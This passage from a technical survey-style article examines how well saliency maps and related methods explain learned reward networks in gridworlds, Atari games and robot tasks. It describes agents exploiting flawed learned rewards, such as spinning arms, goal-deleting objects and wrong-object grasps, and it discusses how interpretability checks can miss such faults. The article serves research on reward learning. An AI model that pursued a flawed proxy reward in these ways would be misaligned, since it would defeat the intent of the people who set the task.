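In TwoGoals the network's output on a goal was wrong by about 1, which is the whole range of the true reward, but the policy performed almost as well. Much smaller errors can change behaviour completely, as in the earlier example of a network that swaps rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. If those are the rewards per step in the top left and bottom right corners, the swap makes an agent that starts halfway between them go to the bottom right instead of the top left.

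The damage from such a swap depends on the true reward. If the original values were correct, the agent loses only 0.01 per step by going to the wrong corner. The swap is dangerous when the network gives nearly equal rewards to two outcomes whose true rewards are far apart, such as 0.50 to a corner worth 1 and 0.51 to a corner worth nothing.

Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative, meaning that the methods highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. That describes TwoGoals well. But the example of the two corners suggests the methods can also miss important errors, since maps of a network before and after such a swap could look almost identical. Michaud and colleagues warn in their broader impact statement that the methods might create a false sense of security.

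### An object that deletes the goals

The learned reward would fail badly in some other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes all the goal blocks once the agent reaches it. They did not build this environment, but the prediction is fairly safe because the network's output was close to 1 on hand-made inputs with no goal.

Suppose one goal is ten steps away, the object is five steps away, and every episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent walks to the goal and stays, it covers the goal from step 10 onwards and collects a learned reward of about 11. If it goes to the object instead, the goal is gone from step 5 onwards, and the agent collects about 16. The true returns would be 11 and 0. With two goals, the incentive to go to the object is even stronger, because covering one goal earns about 0 per step and deleting both earns about 1.

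Knowing only that the network depends on $s'$ would not have been enough to predict this, but someone who knew the rule could have predicted it without training a policy. They might also have wrongly predicted a failure in TwoGoals. The rule is useful only when combined with reasoning about which situations the agent can reach and how their rewards compare.

### Simplifying the reward before looking at it

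Since many rewards lead to the same behaviour, one could choose the simplest of them and inspect that. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, developed this idea in response to the work of Michaud and colleagues. They use a family of changes called potential shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds an extra term to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$:

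$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight on a reward one step later. With $\gamma = 1$, the added terms cancel in pairs over an episode and leave only $\Phi$ of the last state minus $\Phi$ of the first. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the total change depends only on where the agent started, which it can't control, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

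Shaping can still greatly change a saliency map, even though it leaves the best policies the same. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, each step towards the goal earns an extra 1 and each step away loses 1, so the agent's position in both images affects the reward on every step. A map of the shaped reward would mark the agent wherever it is, while a map of the original reward might mark very little.

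Jenner and Gleave adjust $\Phi$ automatically to make the rewards as sparse or as smooth as possible. In a 10 by 10 gridworld, this recovered something close to the original reward from versions they had deliberately complicated. It worked much less well on rewards learned from synthetic preferences, where the goal became somewhat easier to see but the result was still very noisy. They take this noise as a sign that the network had learned real errors and not just a complicated form of the right reward. They plotted the rewards directly and did not make saliency maps, so it is unclear how much the method would help with maps.

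A plot of the rewards probably wouldn't have revealed that the CoinFlipGoal network looks for a missing goal, because its rewards were already simple and correct on ordinary transitions. The gradient map gave a useful clue because it measures how the output would respond to changes in the image, including changes that never happen in the game.

### Four methods that did not work

The four more elaborate methods that performed poorly for Michaud and colleagues were integrated gradients and the following:

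- DeepLift, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference image
- Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each feature to many combinations of the others
- Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse map from a late layer with a detailed gradient map

They give no figures for any of the four, so their result is a reason for caution and not a measurement.

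The choice of reference image may partly explain the problem with integrated gradients. The method's scores add up to the network's output for the real image minus its output for the reference. A blank grid is a natural reference, but it contains no goal, and this network gives a high reward when the goal is missing. Its output for the blank grid would therefore be about 1, the same as when the agent reaches the goal, so the scores for the most important moment in the episode would add up to roughly zero. DeepLift's scores add up in the same way. Nobody has reported whether this is what went wrong.

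### Comparing stretches of behaviour

Making inputs by hand takes time, and someone has to think of them. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates part of the work. Its method finds a short stretch of the agent's behaviour, rather than a single image to edit, and generates an alternative that starts from the same state but continues with different actions. The user sees both stretches and the average reward per step for each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets +2, which suggests that the reward penalises swerving.

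They compare stretches because a series of actions can matter in a way that no single state reveals, and because an edited state might be impossible to reach. Every alternative comes from actions the agent could take, which makes the explanations more realistic but would have been a disadvantage in CoinFlipGoal. No sequence of actions there leads to a grid with two goals, or to one where the goal is missing even though the agent hasn't reached it. The network's rewards on reachable transitions were about right, so comparing pairs of trajectories would have made the network look sound.

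The method selects a pair using a weighted sum of six criteria. The two stretches should have very different rewards, be otherwise similar, and be short. The pair should differ from earlier pairs and start at a moment when the policy strongly favours some actions over others. The alternative should also be something a policy trained on this reward might do, which the method judges by whether the alternative earns a high reward.

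Wehner and colleagues tested two ways of searching for high-scoring pairs and compared both with random alternatives. One is a tree search, which tries many continuations from each state and concentrates on the promising ones. The other makes three moves that depart from the original and then follows the agent's policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step.

The test used a gridworld representing a burning building with seven people to rescue. Each rescue earns a true reward of 10, and each step spent using a fire extinguisher earns 1. Every episode lasts 75 steps. The reward network learned from 1,000 expert trajectories by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, the reward network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a policy's, while the policy trains to earn the reward that the network assigns.

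Wehner and colleagues used a small neural network instead of human readers to evaluate the explanations. They trained it on 800 explanations, giving it 46 hand-written features of each stretch, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the extinguisher. It learned to predict the average rewards and the difference between them. They then measured how well its predictions correlated with the reward network's outputs on 600 other explanations.

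The stand-in learned the most from the tree search, less from the departures followed by the policy, and much less from random alternatives. Wehner and colleagues chose the best of 30 sets of weights for each of the two search methods, an advantage the random method could not have. No correlation was higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in reward. Some of the remaining variation may be due to the reward network itself, which often gave different rewards to situations that looked alike.

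The results also depended on which model stood in for the human reader. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear model, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the tree search no longer came first. A human reader differs from both models, most obviously because a person can't study 800 examples with 46 features each. The experiment shows that the explanations contain usable information about this one reward network, but it doesn't show that a person would notice a fault in it.

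Correlation also ignores any constant added to the reward. That is reasonable when every episode lasts 75 steps, but it is a limitation when the agent can end an episode early, for example by falling into a pit. A reader could then predict the differences between rewards perfectly and still not know whether the agent would try to end the episode.

A stricter test is to alter the input in the way an explanation suggests and check whether the reward changes as predicted. Michaud and colleagues did this by hand, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) does it on a larger scale for reward models that score text. On one of these models, its explanations passed the combined test of adding and removing the feature 48.44% of the time, compared with 35.57% for explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

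## Seaquest and Breakout: a reward network that reads the score display

A person can check a gridworld by eye, but an Atari screen has too many pixels for that. Michaud and colleagues next trained one reward network for Breakout and another for Seaquest, with the score left visible. Brown and colleagues had covered the score in 2019 to prevent its use as a shortcut, so these networks show what can happen when the shortcut is available.

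### The networks and the blur

Each network takes the four latest frames as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images and predicts one reward. The true reward is 1 when the player scores and 0 otherwise. As in the gridworld, Michaud and colleagues trained both networks by regression on an expert policy's transitions.

The networks have the form $R(s')$, so their only input is the state after the action. They can still compare the screen before and after the action, because three of the four frames in $s'$ come from earlier time steps.

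Michaud and colleagues made their maps with the blur that Greydanus and colleagues designed for Atari agents, and kept the original setting of $\sigma = 3$. Each pixel of the blurred copy is an average of its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of three pixels.

After a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 3$ pixels, a single bright pixel on a dark background keeps only $1/(2\pi\sigma^2)$ of its brightness, or about 1.8%. The Breakout ball covers only a pixel or two at this resolution, so the blur nearly deletes it. A stretch of intact wall is more uniform and changes less, so any Breakout map made this way is probably biased towards the ball.

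### What the maps marked, and why

In Breakout, the ball was the most salient object. Michaud and colleagues thought this made sense, because a network can safely output 0 when the ball is far from the bricks and 1 when it is close and moving towards them. They were surprised that the most consistently salient region in Seaquest was the score display.

Breakout also displays a score, and the blur smears small digits in both games. Only the Seaquest map singled out the score, so the blur alone can't explain that result. Each game therefore acts as a rough control for the other, and the 2019 heat maps had no such control.

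This is because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same time step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. The table shows the timing with made-up scores.

| | Step before | Player scores | Step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score on the Seaquest screen | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Score on the Breakout screen | 12 | 12 | 13 |

When the player scores in Seaquest, the newest frame shows 60 and the three older frames show 40. One step later the stack contains 40, 40, 60 and 60, and the true reward is back to 0. The network can predict the reward by comparing one small area of the screen in the two newest frames. A convolutional network can do this easily because its first layer has separate weights for each frame and can subtract one frame from another.

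In Breakout, all four frames still show a score of 12 when the reward arrives. By the time the display changes, the true reward is usually 0 again, so the change doesn't help predict it. The network had to use something else in the frames, such as the ball.

The Seaquest score is an unusual spurious cue because it is almost never misleading within the game, where the display changes only when the player earns points. But the change is a result of scoring, not a cause, so a network that relies on it may have learned nothing about submarines or enemies. Michaud and colleagues point out that real tasks rarely include such a display, and they recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari.

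### Removing the score

They then removed the score from the screen and recorded each network's output over time, without retraining. The Breakout network still output 0 or 1 at the right moments. The Seaquest network's output became much noisier.

The maps had correctly indicated which network would break. This is good evidence of faithfulness, although with only two networks, a random guess would have been right half the time. The test also isn't fully independent of the maps, because wiping out the score is a larger version of blurring it. It still adds some evidence, since the maps cover individual frames and the test ran over a stretch of play.

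The Seaquest network's output fluctuated when the score was removed, so something else on the screen must have affected it. If the network only detected changes in the score area, the output would have stayed near 0, because that area was now constant. Perhaps the network had learned another cue to the reward, or perhaps the missing score made the whole image so unfamiliar that the output became erratic.

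### What the policies earned

Michaud and colleagues also used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies for 10 million time steps, some on the learned reward and others, as controls, on the true reward. All returns below use the true reward, and the last column divides the learned-reward result by its control.

| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
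|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 0.58 |

Relative to the controls, removing the score hurt the Breakout policy more than the Seaquest policy, the opposite of what one would expect from the maps. The ratio rose from 0.41 to 0.58 in Seaquest, where the reward predictions had broken down, and fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in Breakout, where they had not changed.

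In Seaquest, the ratio rose after the score was removed because the control, the policy trained on the true reward, did much worse. Its score fell by 47%, while the learned-reward policy's fell by 24%, from 712.0 to 540.0. If the control had scored about 1,324 instead of 934, the ratio would have stayed at 0.41. The table also has no error bars and doesn't give the number of training runs, so these results don't show that removing the score helped.

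The fall in the controls is odd, because removing the score from the screen does not change the true reward. It might be variation between training runs, in which case the variation is large enough to obscure every comparison in the table. Or the policy network may benefit from seeing the score, for example to judge how far the game has progressed. In that case the experiment mixes two effects, because it hides the score from both the policy and the reward network. A cleaner experiment would hide the score only from the reward network.

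The figures support the weaker claim that a noisy reward was still good enough to train a policy that could play. Michaud and colleagues describe the Seaquest policy as better than random. Its score of 540 is unlikely to come from survival alone, since a policy trained on a constant reward of 1 per step scored only 1 point in Seaquest in the D-REX experiments. Noise does little harm if it averages out over an episode and better policies still receive higher total rewards, much as they did with the shifted reward in TwoGoals.

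### A shortfall that the maps don't explain

With the score on the screen, both learned rewards produced policies that scored only about 40% as much as their controls. This is a larger problem than any that appeared once the score was removed, and neither saliency map explains it.

The Seaquest result is especially puzzling. A network that reliably detects changes in the score should reproduce the true reward almost perfectly while the score is visible, and a policy trained on it should do about as well as the control. Michaud and colleagues offer no explanation. The network may have made more mistakes in a new policy's clumsy play than in the expert play it learned from.

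Small errors on ordinary steps could also be the cause, because scoring is rare. If the network output 0.02 instead of 0 on every step without a point, 1,000 such steps would add as much reward as 20 scoring events. Like the survival bonus in D-REX, this constant error would not appear in a saliency map.

Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative partly because of the Seaquest score. Breakout points to the opposite risk, that a map gives no sign of a problem. The Breakout network's map marked the ball, and its predictions looked right with or without the score, yet policies trained on it reached only 39% and 35% of their controls' performance. Michaud and colleagues warn of a false sense of security, which seems apt here, and say engineers should not trust these techniques too much.

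They suggest that better methods would ignore changes in reward that don't affect the best policy. They propose starting with EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that disregards potential shaping and positive rescaling. Researchers normally use EPIC to compare a learned reward with the true one, but they could also use it to compare the Seaquest network's outputs with and without the score. This would give a better idea of whether the noise matters than the size of the change alone.

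### Reading digits or detecting change

The Seaquest map shows where the network is sensitive but not what it computes there. Michaud and colleagues note that the network doesn't need to interpret the digits, because detecting a change in them is enough. They did not test whether it works that way.

Blurring the score can't show whether the network recognises numbers or detects any change in the display. The blur smears the digits and, if it covers all four frames, also weakens the difference between the old score and the new one. Both kinds of network would respond, and their saliency maps could look identical. Removing the score has the same limitation.

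Editing the score display would distinguish between the two explanations. The inputs below use the same game picture, taken from a moment when nothing has earned points, so only the score area differs.

| Score in the four frames, oldest first | Output if the network detects any change | Output if it recognises a rising number |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, 60, 60, 40 | 1 | 0 |
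| 40, 40, 40, and 40 in a dimmer grey | 1 | 0 |

The dimmed digits are useful because the score never falls during training. A network that recognised digits might therefore have learned only that the numbers differ. It would then output 1 for the falling score as well, but it should still output 0 when only the brightness of the digits changes. Real outputs would probably lie between 0 and 1, so the comparison should cover many game pictures.

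The answer would matter if the score display ever changed when no point had been scored. If the display flickered, a network that detected any change would give a reward for each flicker, and an agent that could cause flickering would have an incentive to do so.

### A weaker cue behind the score

The network may also have learned something about the game, such as what the screen looks like when a torpedo hits an enemy. The score would make this knowledge redundant, as in the earlier example of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where covering one input has no effect while the other is present. A map made with the score visible could then show little salience on the enemies, even though they could affect the output if the score were hidden.

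A reward network can learn such a cue. Brown and colleagues trained their Seaquest network with the score covered, and its map marked the submarine and nearby enemies. In the frame with the lowest predicted reward, an enemy is about to hit the submarine after the player's shot has missed. But that network could not use the score. Once a network predicts the reward well from the score, little error remains for other features to reduce, so training does less to make the network learn them.

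The direct test is to take transitions in which the player scores and paste the old score over the new one. If the output drops to 0, the network uses only the display. If it stays well above the output for ordinary steps, the network also uses another cue. Pasting the old score is better than removing the score because the screen still looks normal, so an erratic output is less likely. The reverse edit, changing the score while nothing happens in the game, is also useful because it tests whether the display alone produces the full reward.

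Another quick check is to make a new occlusion map with the score frozen in all four frames. With this dominant cue held constant, blurring an enemy or the submarine might reveal an influence that did not appear in the original map.

Michaud and colleagues report none of these tests for Atari, although they had used hand-made inputs successfully in the gridworld. Editing a score display is far easier than moving a ball or an enemy, because it only requires painting over a small part of the image. Saliency maps for agents that play Amidar also highlight the score, which raises related questions.

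### Reward networks with image input since then

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the Seaquest and Breakout experiments, and no study from 2025 or 2026 that applies saliency maps to reward networks with image input. In 2024, Wehner and colleagues wrote that only Michaud and colleagues had tried to interpret deep, learned reward functions. This overlooks the T-REX maps, but such work does seem to be rare.

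Interest has moved to other methods and models. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, has a short section on evaluating rewards through interpretable representations. It recommends simplifying the reward, as Jenner and Gleave did, or watching the resulting policy, and leaves out saliency maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks saliency maps during training, but only those of agents. *reward-lens* (2026) is a library of tools for looking inside reward models, tested on two models that score text.

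Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent experiment on images in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They trained reward networks on preferences for tasks in which a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. On the task of picking up a cube, a standard Bradley-Terry network ranked 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly before the swap and 16.7% afterwards.

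Those two figures add up to 100%, as expected if the network ranks by colour alone, because swapping the colours would then reverse every ranking. Pushing was less affected, with accuracy falling from 100% to 61%, so the same kind of cue can dominate in one task and only contribute in another. Hwang and colleagues found this by altering the inputs, as in the score-removal test, without making any saliency maps.

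They also trained policies on the learned rewards in the colour-swapped scenes, in a version of the experiment that used numerical inputs instead of images. More accurate rewards generally led to more successful policies, unlike in the Seaquest table. This is probably in part because a colour-based reward can directly favour handling the wrong cube, while noise in the Seaquest reward need not favour any particular mistake.

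Elapsed time is a cue rather like the score display for newer robot reward models, because successful demonstrations advance steadily and time can easily stand in for progress. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems that judge videos of robots at work. A common metric measures whether later frames get higher scores. A control that used only elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000 on this metric, higher than any of the systems.

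Liang and colleagues separated time from progress with videos in which the robot fails or undoes its work. On most of these videos, the scores from nearly two thirds of the systems followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. Five of the nine systems they plotted lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before the fall.

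## Robot control: gradients of rewards learned from preferences

Tien and colleagues studied reward networks for three simulated robot tasks. The inputs are lists of measurements instead of images, as in Atari games. One task has 13 inputs, such as joint velocities and torques, and the other two have about 40 each. Each gradient therefore corresponds to a named quantity. The true reward is a known formula, so a reader can also work out what the gradient should be.

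In Reacher, the first task, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a larger arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

### High accuracy and failed policies

Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded 324 trajectories, replacing between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in all 52,326 pairs. They trained a small network on these comparisons, then trained a policy on the network's output for a million steps. The results below are averages over three runs.

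| Task | Test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Each network gave a higher total reward to the failing policy than to the one trained on the true reward, so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. In Reacher, the failing policy's total was 45.0 and the other policy's was 3.4.

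Tien and colleagues measured accuracy on new trajectories, but they made these in the same way as the training data, by adding noise to the expert. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the learned reward's accuracy on behaviour that a noisy expert wouldn't produce. More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. In Reacher, increasing the training data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised accuracy from 0.939 to 0.966 and success from 0.040 to 0.100, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

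### What the gradients showed

To make a map, Tien and colleagues fed one episode of the trained policy through the reward network and computed the signed gradient of the network's output with respect to each measurement at every time step.

The true reward in Reacher is

$$R = -\lVert d \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the fingertip's position minus the target's and $a$ holds the two torques. Joint velocity doesn't appear in the formula, so its gradient should be zero. The learned reward had a slight positive gradient for both joint velocities, and the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had a slight tendency to have high velocity too.

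Tien and colleagues also report a wrong sign for $d_y$, the difference along the y-axis, because the learned reward rises as $d_y$ increases. But the correct gradient, $-d_y/\lVert d\rVert$, is positive when $d_y$ is negative. The error is that the learned gradient stays positive on the other side of the target, where it should be negative. Similarly, the network rewarded the second torque at nearly every step, but the correct gradient is $-2a_2$, so a positive gradient is an error only when the torque is positive.

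The case is clearer in Feeding. The gradient for the y-axis difference between spoon and mouth was positive and almost constant throughout the episode. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the difference is negative and increasing it brings the spoon closer. The gradient should have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth, but it stayed positive, so the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Because the network was using a relevant measurement, a map without signs would not have revealed the error.

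In Itch Scratching, the gradients were large and positive for two components of the distance to the itch and for the commands to the last two of the arm's seven joints. The policy turned the last section of the arm in a circle near the itch without scratching it. The gradients also stayed roughly constant over the episode, but real scratching depends on whether the tool is touching the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and is not pressing too hard.

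A gradient map is poorly suited to a reward that arrives only when several conditions hold. Such a reward is flat on either side of each threshold, so even a correct network might show almost no gradient for scratching at most time steps. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched.

### A small gradient on a quantity that can grow

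The slight gradient on joint velocity doesn't by itself explain why the Reacher policy spun instead of reaching. Tien and colleagues therefore put a second map beside the first to show how much each measurement varied over the episode. The joint velocities had very large ranges.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the learned reward is $-5 \times \text{distance} + 0.05 \times \text{speed}$.

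| Measurement | Gradient | Range in training data | Largest effect | Range under trained policy | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | −5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Joint speed | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 100 | 5 |

In the training data, speed changes the reward by at most 0.2, so it rarely affects which trajectory ranks higher, and test accuracy stays high. An arm resting on the target earns 0 per step. An arm spinning at a speed of 100 at a distance of 0.4 earns $-2$ for distance and $5$ for speed, a total of $3$. The policy therefore learns to spin, even though the reward's gradient for speed is 100 times smaller than its gradient for distance.

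The size of a gradient also depends on the input's unit. Converting speed from radians to degrees per second makes its gradient about 57 times smaller and its range 57 times larger, without changing the reward. Comparing raw gradients across different measurements therefore means little unless we know the range of each.

Multiplying the gradient by the range gives only an estimate, since the gradient may change over that range. The networks here use leaky ReLU activations, which make the reward piecewise linear. Far enough out in any direction, the slope becomes constant, and if it is positive, the reward grows without limit. The range can also miss a cause, because an arm that spins at a steady 100 from the first step has a range of zero but still collects the extra 5 every time.

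### Reading a map after the failure

Tien and colleagues made these maps from episodes of the trained policy, so the maps could not have served as a warning before training. They already knew that the arm was spinning, which made it much easier to pick out velocity from 13 gradients. Nobody tested whether a reader who didn't know the outcome could tell a good reward from a bad one.

Another of their experiments suggests that this would be hard. They trained a Feeding reward without information about the food, and the resulting policy succeeded in only 4% of episodes. The reward's saliency map showed a large weight on the y-axis difference, but they note a similar weight in the network that could observe the food, whose policy succeeded 97.3% of the time.

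A saliency map can serve as a warning only if it is made from the training data, but the gradient may be different in the states that the policy later reaches. Tien and colleagues measured this kind of change with EPIC, a distance between reward functions. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training states (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states its policy visited (0.707 against 0.598).

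A possible compromise is to multiply each gradient by the measurement's physical limit, such as a joint's top speed, instead of its range in the data. Doing so might have raised suspicion about velocity in Reacher before any policy was trained, but Tien and colleagues did not try it.

They also don't report the obvious counterfactual test of setting the velocities to zero in a state where the arm is spinning and measuring how far the reward falls. The closest they come is a retraining experiment, in which removing the inputs that the true reward doesn't use improved the Reacher policy drastically but didn't help in Feeding. This fits the maps, because the suspect input was irrelevant to the true reward in Reacher but not in Feeding. The evidence is indirect, though, because the Reacher experiment also removed the joint angles and the target's coordinates.

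### Pixels have no names

The same failure occurs with images. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on rewards from a model that interprets images and text. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

A gradient map would be much harder to interpret if the reward network took images as input. No pixel stands for joint velocity, and the same pixel may show the gripper in one frame and the table in the next. There is usually no formula for what a pixel's gradient should be. If the map marks the arm, the network might be using the arm's position, movement or just its colour. Input ranges would also help less. Because a pixel's brightness has a fixed maximum, a policy has to find unfamiliar images that score well and can't simply keep increasing one input.

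Some image-based robot rewards have published heat maps. In *Learning on the Job*, Nair, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge from a camera image whether a real robot had plugged a connector into its socket. They compared a plain network with one whose training limited its use of details specific to individual connectors. Their maps used Grad-CAM, which weights activity in a late layer by gradients. The plain network's maps often marked the gripper or the bench, while the other network's maps marked the connector and socket. On five unfamiliar connectors, the plain network was 76% accurate and the other was 88% accurate.

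The policy results support the maps less clearly. With the plain reward, the robot succeeded in 20 of 80 attempts after practising on four new connectors. Changing only the reward network raised this to 34, but nearly all of the gain came from one connector, and the robot did worse on two of the four. The total reached 70 when Nair and colleagues applied the same training method to the policy as well. They show maps only for successful insertions, and the maps are 6 by 6 cells, which is coarse for separating a connector from the gripper holding it.

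*What Matters to You?* (2023) shows a similar contrast for a simulated arm that should push two objects to a goal together. Maps of a plain preference-trained network highlighted the arm and the background, while maps from an alternative method highlighted the objects and the goal. Policies succeeded about 70% of the time with the alternative method and no more than about 10% with the plain network. But these maps average the activity inside the network without using the reward output, so a bright region may have no effect on the reward.

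Neither study altered the marked regions, for example by changing the bench or repainting the arm, to see whether this affected the reward. As of December 2026, no one appears to have tested a published heat map for a robot reward model with image input in this way.

### Changing the training

Recent work has mostly tried to stop learned rewards from relying on spurious cues instead of finding those cues afterwards. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but this made performance worse. They also tried 50 rounds of new comparisons that included the latest policy's own behaviour, but the resulting reward still had low test error and produced a poor policy.

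Hwang and colleagues, who ran the colour-swap test on cubes, add a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method represents the trajectory as a vector $\phi$ and the reason as a vector $\psi$, and splits the trajectory into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

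Training makes the first part's contribution to the reward account for the preference. In the stricter version of the method, training also pushes the second part's contribution to be equal for both trajectories.

The formula allows the network to encode colour along the "larger" direction. The method works because several tasks share the same reason for their preferences. The larger cube is red in the picking task and blue in the pushing task, so a single direction can explain both sets of preferences if it encodes size but not if it encodes colour.

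With image inputs and these two tasks, accuracy on picking after the colour swap rose from 16.7% to 70.7%. With four tasks it reached 96.0%. A network trained without reasons also improved, to 53.3%, so some of the gain came from the variety of tasks. All the experiments were in simulation, and a program generated the reasons. People may give vaguer or less accurate ones.

A different group, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, effectively turned a perturbation map into a training target. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 measurements are relevant. Training then adds the penalty

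$$\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|R(s^{(j)})-R(s)\bigr|$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for a relevant measurement and 0 for an irrelevant one, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise added to measurement $j$. The penalty pushes the map's scores for irrelevant inputs towards zero.

On demonstrations from a real robot arm, each learned reward was used to choose the best of a fixed set of trajectories. The loss in true reward from wrong choices was on average 44.8% lower with the penalty than for a method without it. This is an easier test than Reacher, because a policy can't find strange new behaviour when the set of trajectories is fixed. The noise also lies between 0 and 1, so it may not train a network to ignore a velocity of 100. The penalty would not fix the fault in Feeding, where the measurement was relevant but the network used it wrongly.

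Another option is to choose more informative comparisons. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately built spurious cues into gridworlds. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops, so still water tends to coincide with reaching the goal. Their method selects trajectories whose ranking would most reduce the network's uncertainty. In a version with lava, its average return was 17.65 over five runs, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning, which sometimes learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

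### Testing robot rewards by editing the picture

Several papers from 2026 test robot reward models by altering the camera image. *RARM* (2026) added glare, a green tint, a black box and a tilted viewpoint to one successful episode, and the estimated progress still rose almost steadily. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compared two camera views of the same behaviour and found that the reward changed by 3.2% for its own model and 18.5% for an earlier one.

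These edits test whether the reward stays the same when irrelevant details change. A network that tracked only elapsed time, the shortcut that Liang and colleagues exposed, would pass both tests. A fuller test would also include edits that should change the reward, such as moving the target object.

*CriticHack* (2026) connects an image edit to what the policy learns. Training a robot policy on a visual reward model raised its success at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, and the model scored successes above failures, so both usual checks passed. But the policy also acted on the wrong object more often, because training moves a policy towards any outcome that scores higher than the ones it can replace. For example, if success scores 0.9, handling the wrong object 0.5 and doing nothing useful 0.1 (invented numbers), training will replace some of the useless attempts with wrong-object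 attempts.

This can be predicted before training from the scores of the initial policy's attempts alone. The remedy is to render each attempt again with the objects that the instruction doesn't name back in their original positions, and to score the new images. In *CriticHack*, this removed the increase in wrong-object behaviour on both simulated tasks and on a physical robot.

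## Do maps change when the network's weights are randomised?

The experiments so far altered a reward network's input to see how its output changed. Researchers can also test a saliency map by altering the network and keeping the input the same. If they randomise the network's weights, erasing everything it learned, and the map stays the same, the map can't have shown that learning.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests based on this idea and ran them on image classifiers. They explain the reasoning with a function of two inputs:

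$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The gradient of a linear network $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so its gradient map consists of the weights themselves. If training gives weights of 3 and 0.1, the map highlights $x_1$. Replacing them with random values, say 0.2 and −1.5, makes the output depend mostly on $x_2$, so the map should highlight $x_2$ instead.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

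The weight randomisation test keeps the network's architecture and the input image but replaces the learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues did this in stages, starting at the output and moving back one layer or block at a time until every layer was random. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on. They randomised Inception v3, which classifies photographs, in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

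They compared each new map with the original using several measures. Rank correlation is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps, and histograms of gradients compare the directions of their edges.

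The label randomisation test shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 7 may be labelled 2, and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, training until the network got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only do this by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

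### Which methods passed

The table gives the main results of the weight test. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged.

| Method | How it makes the map | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the output | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Activity in a late layer, weighted by gradients | Map changes |
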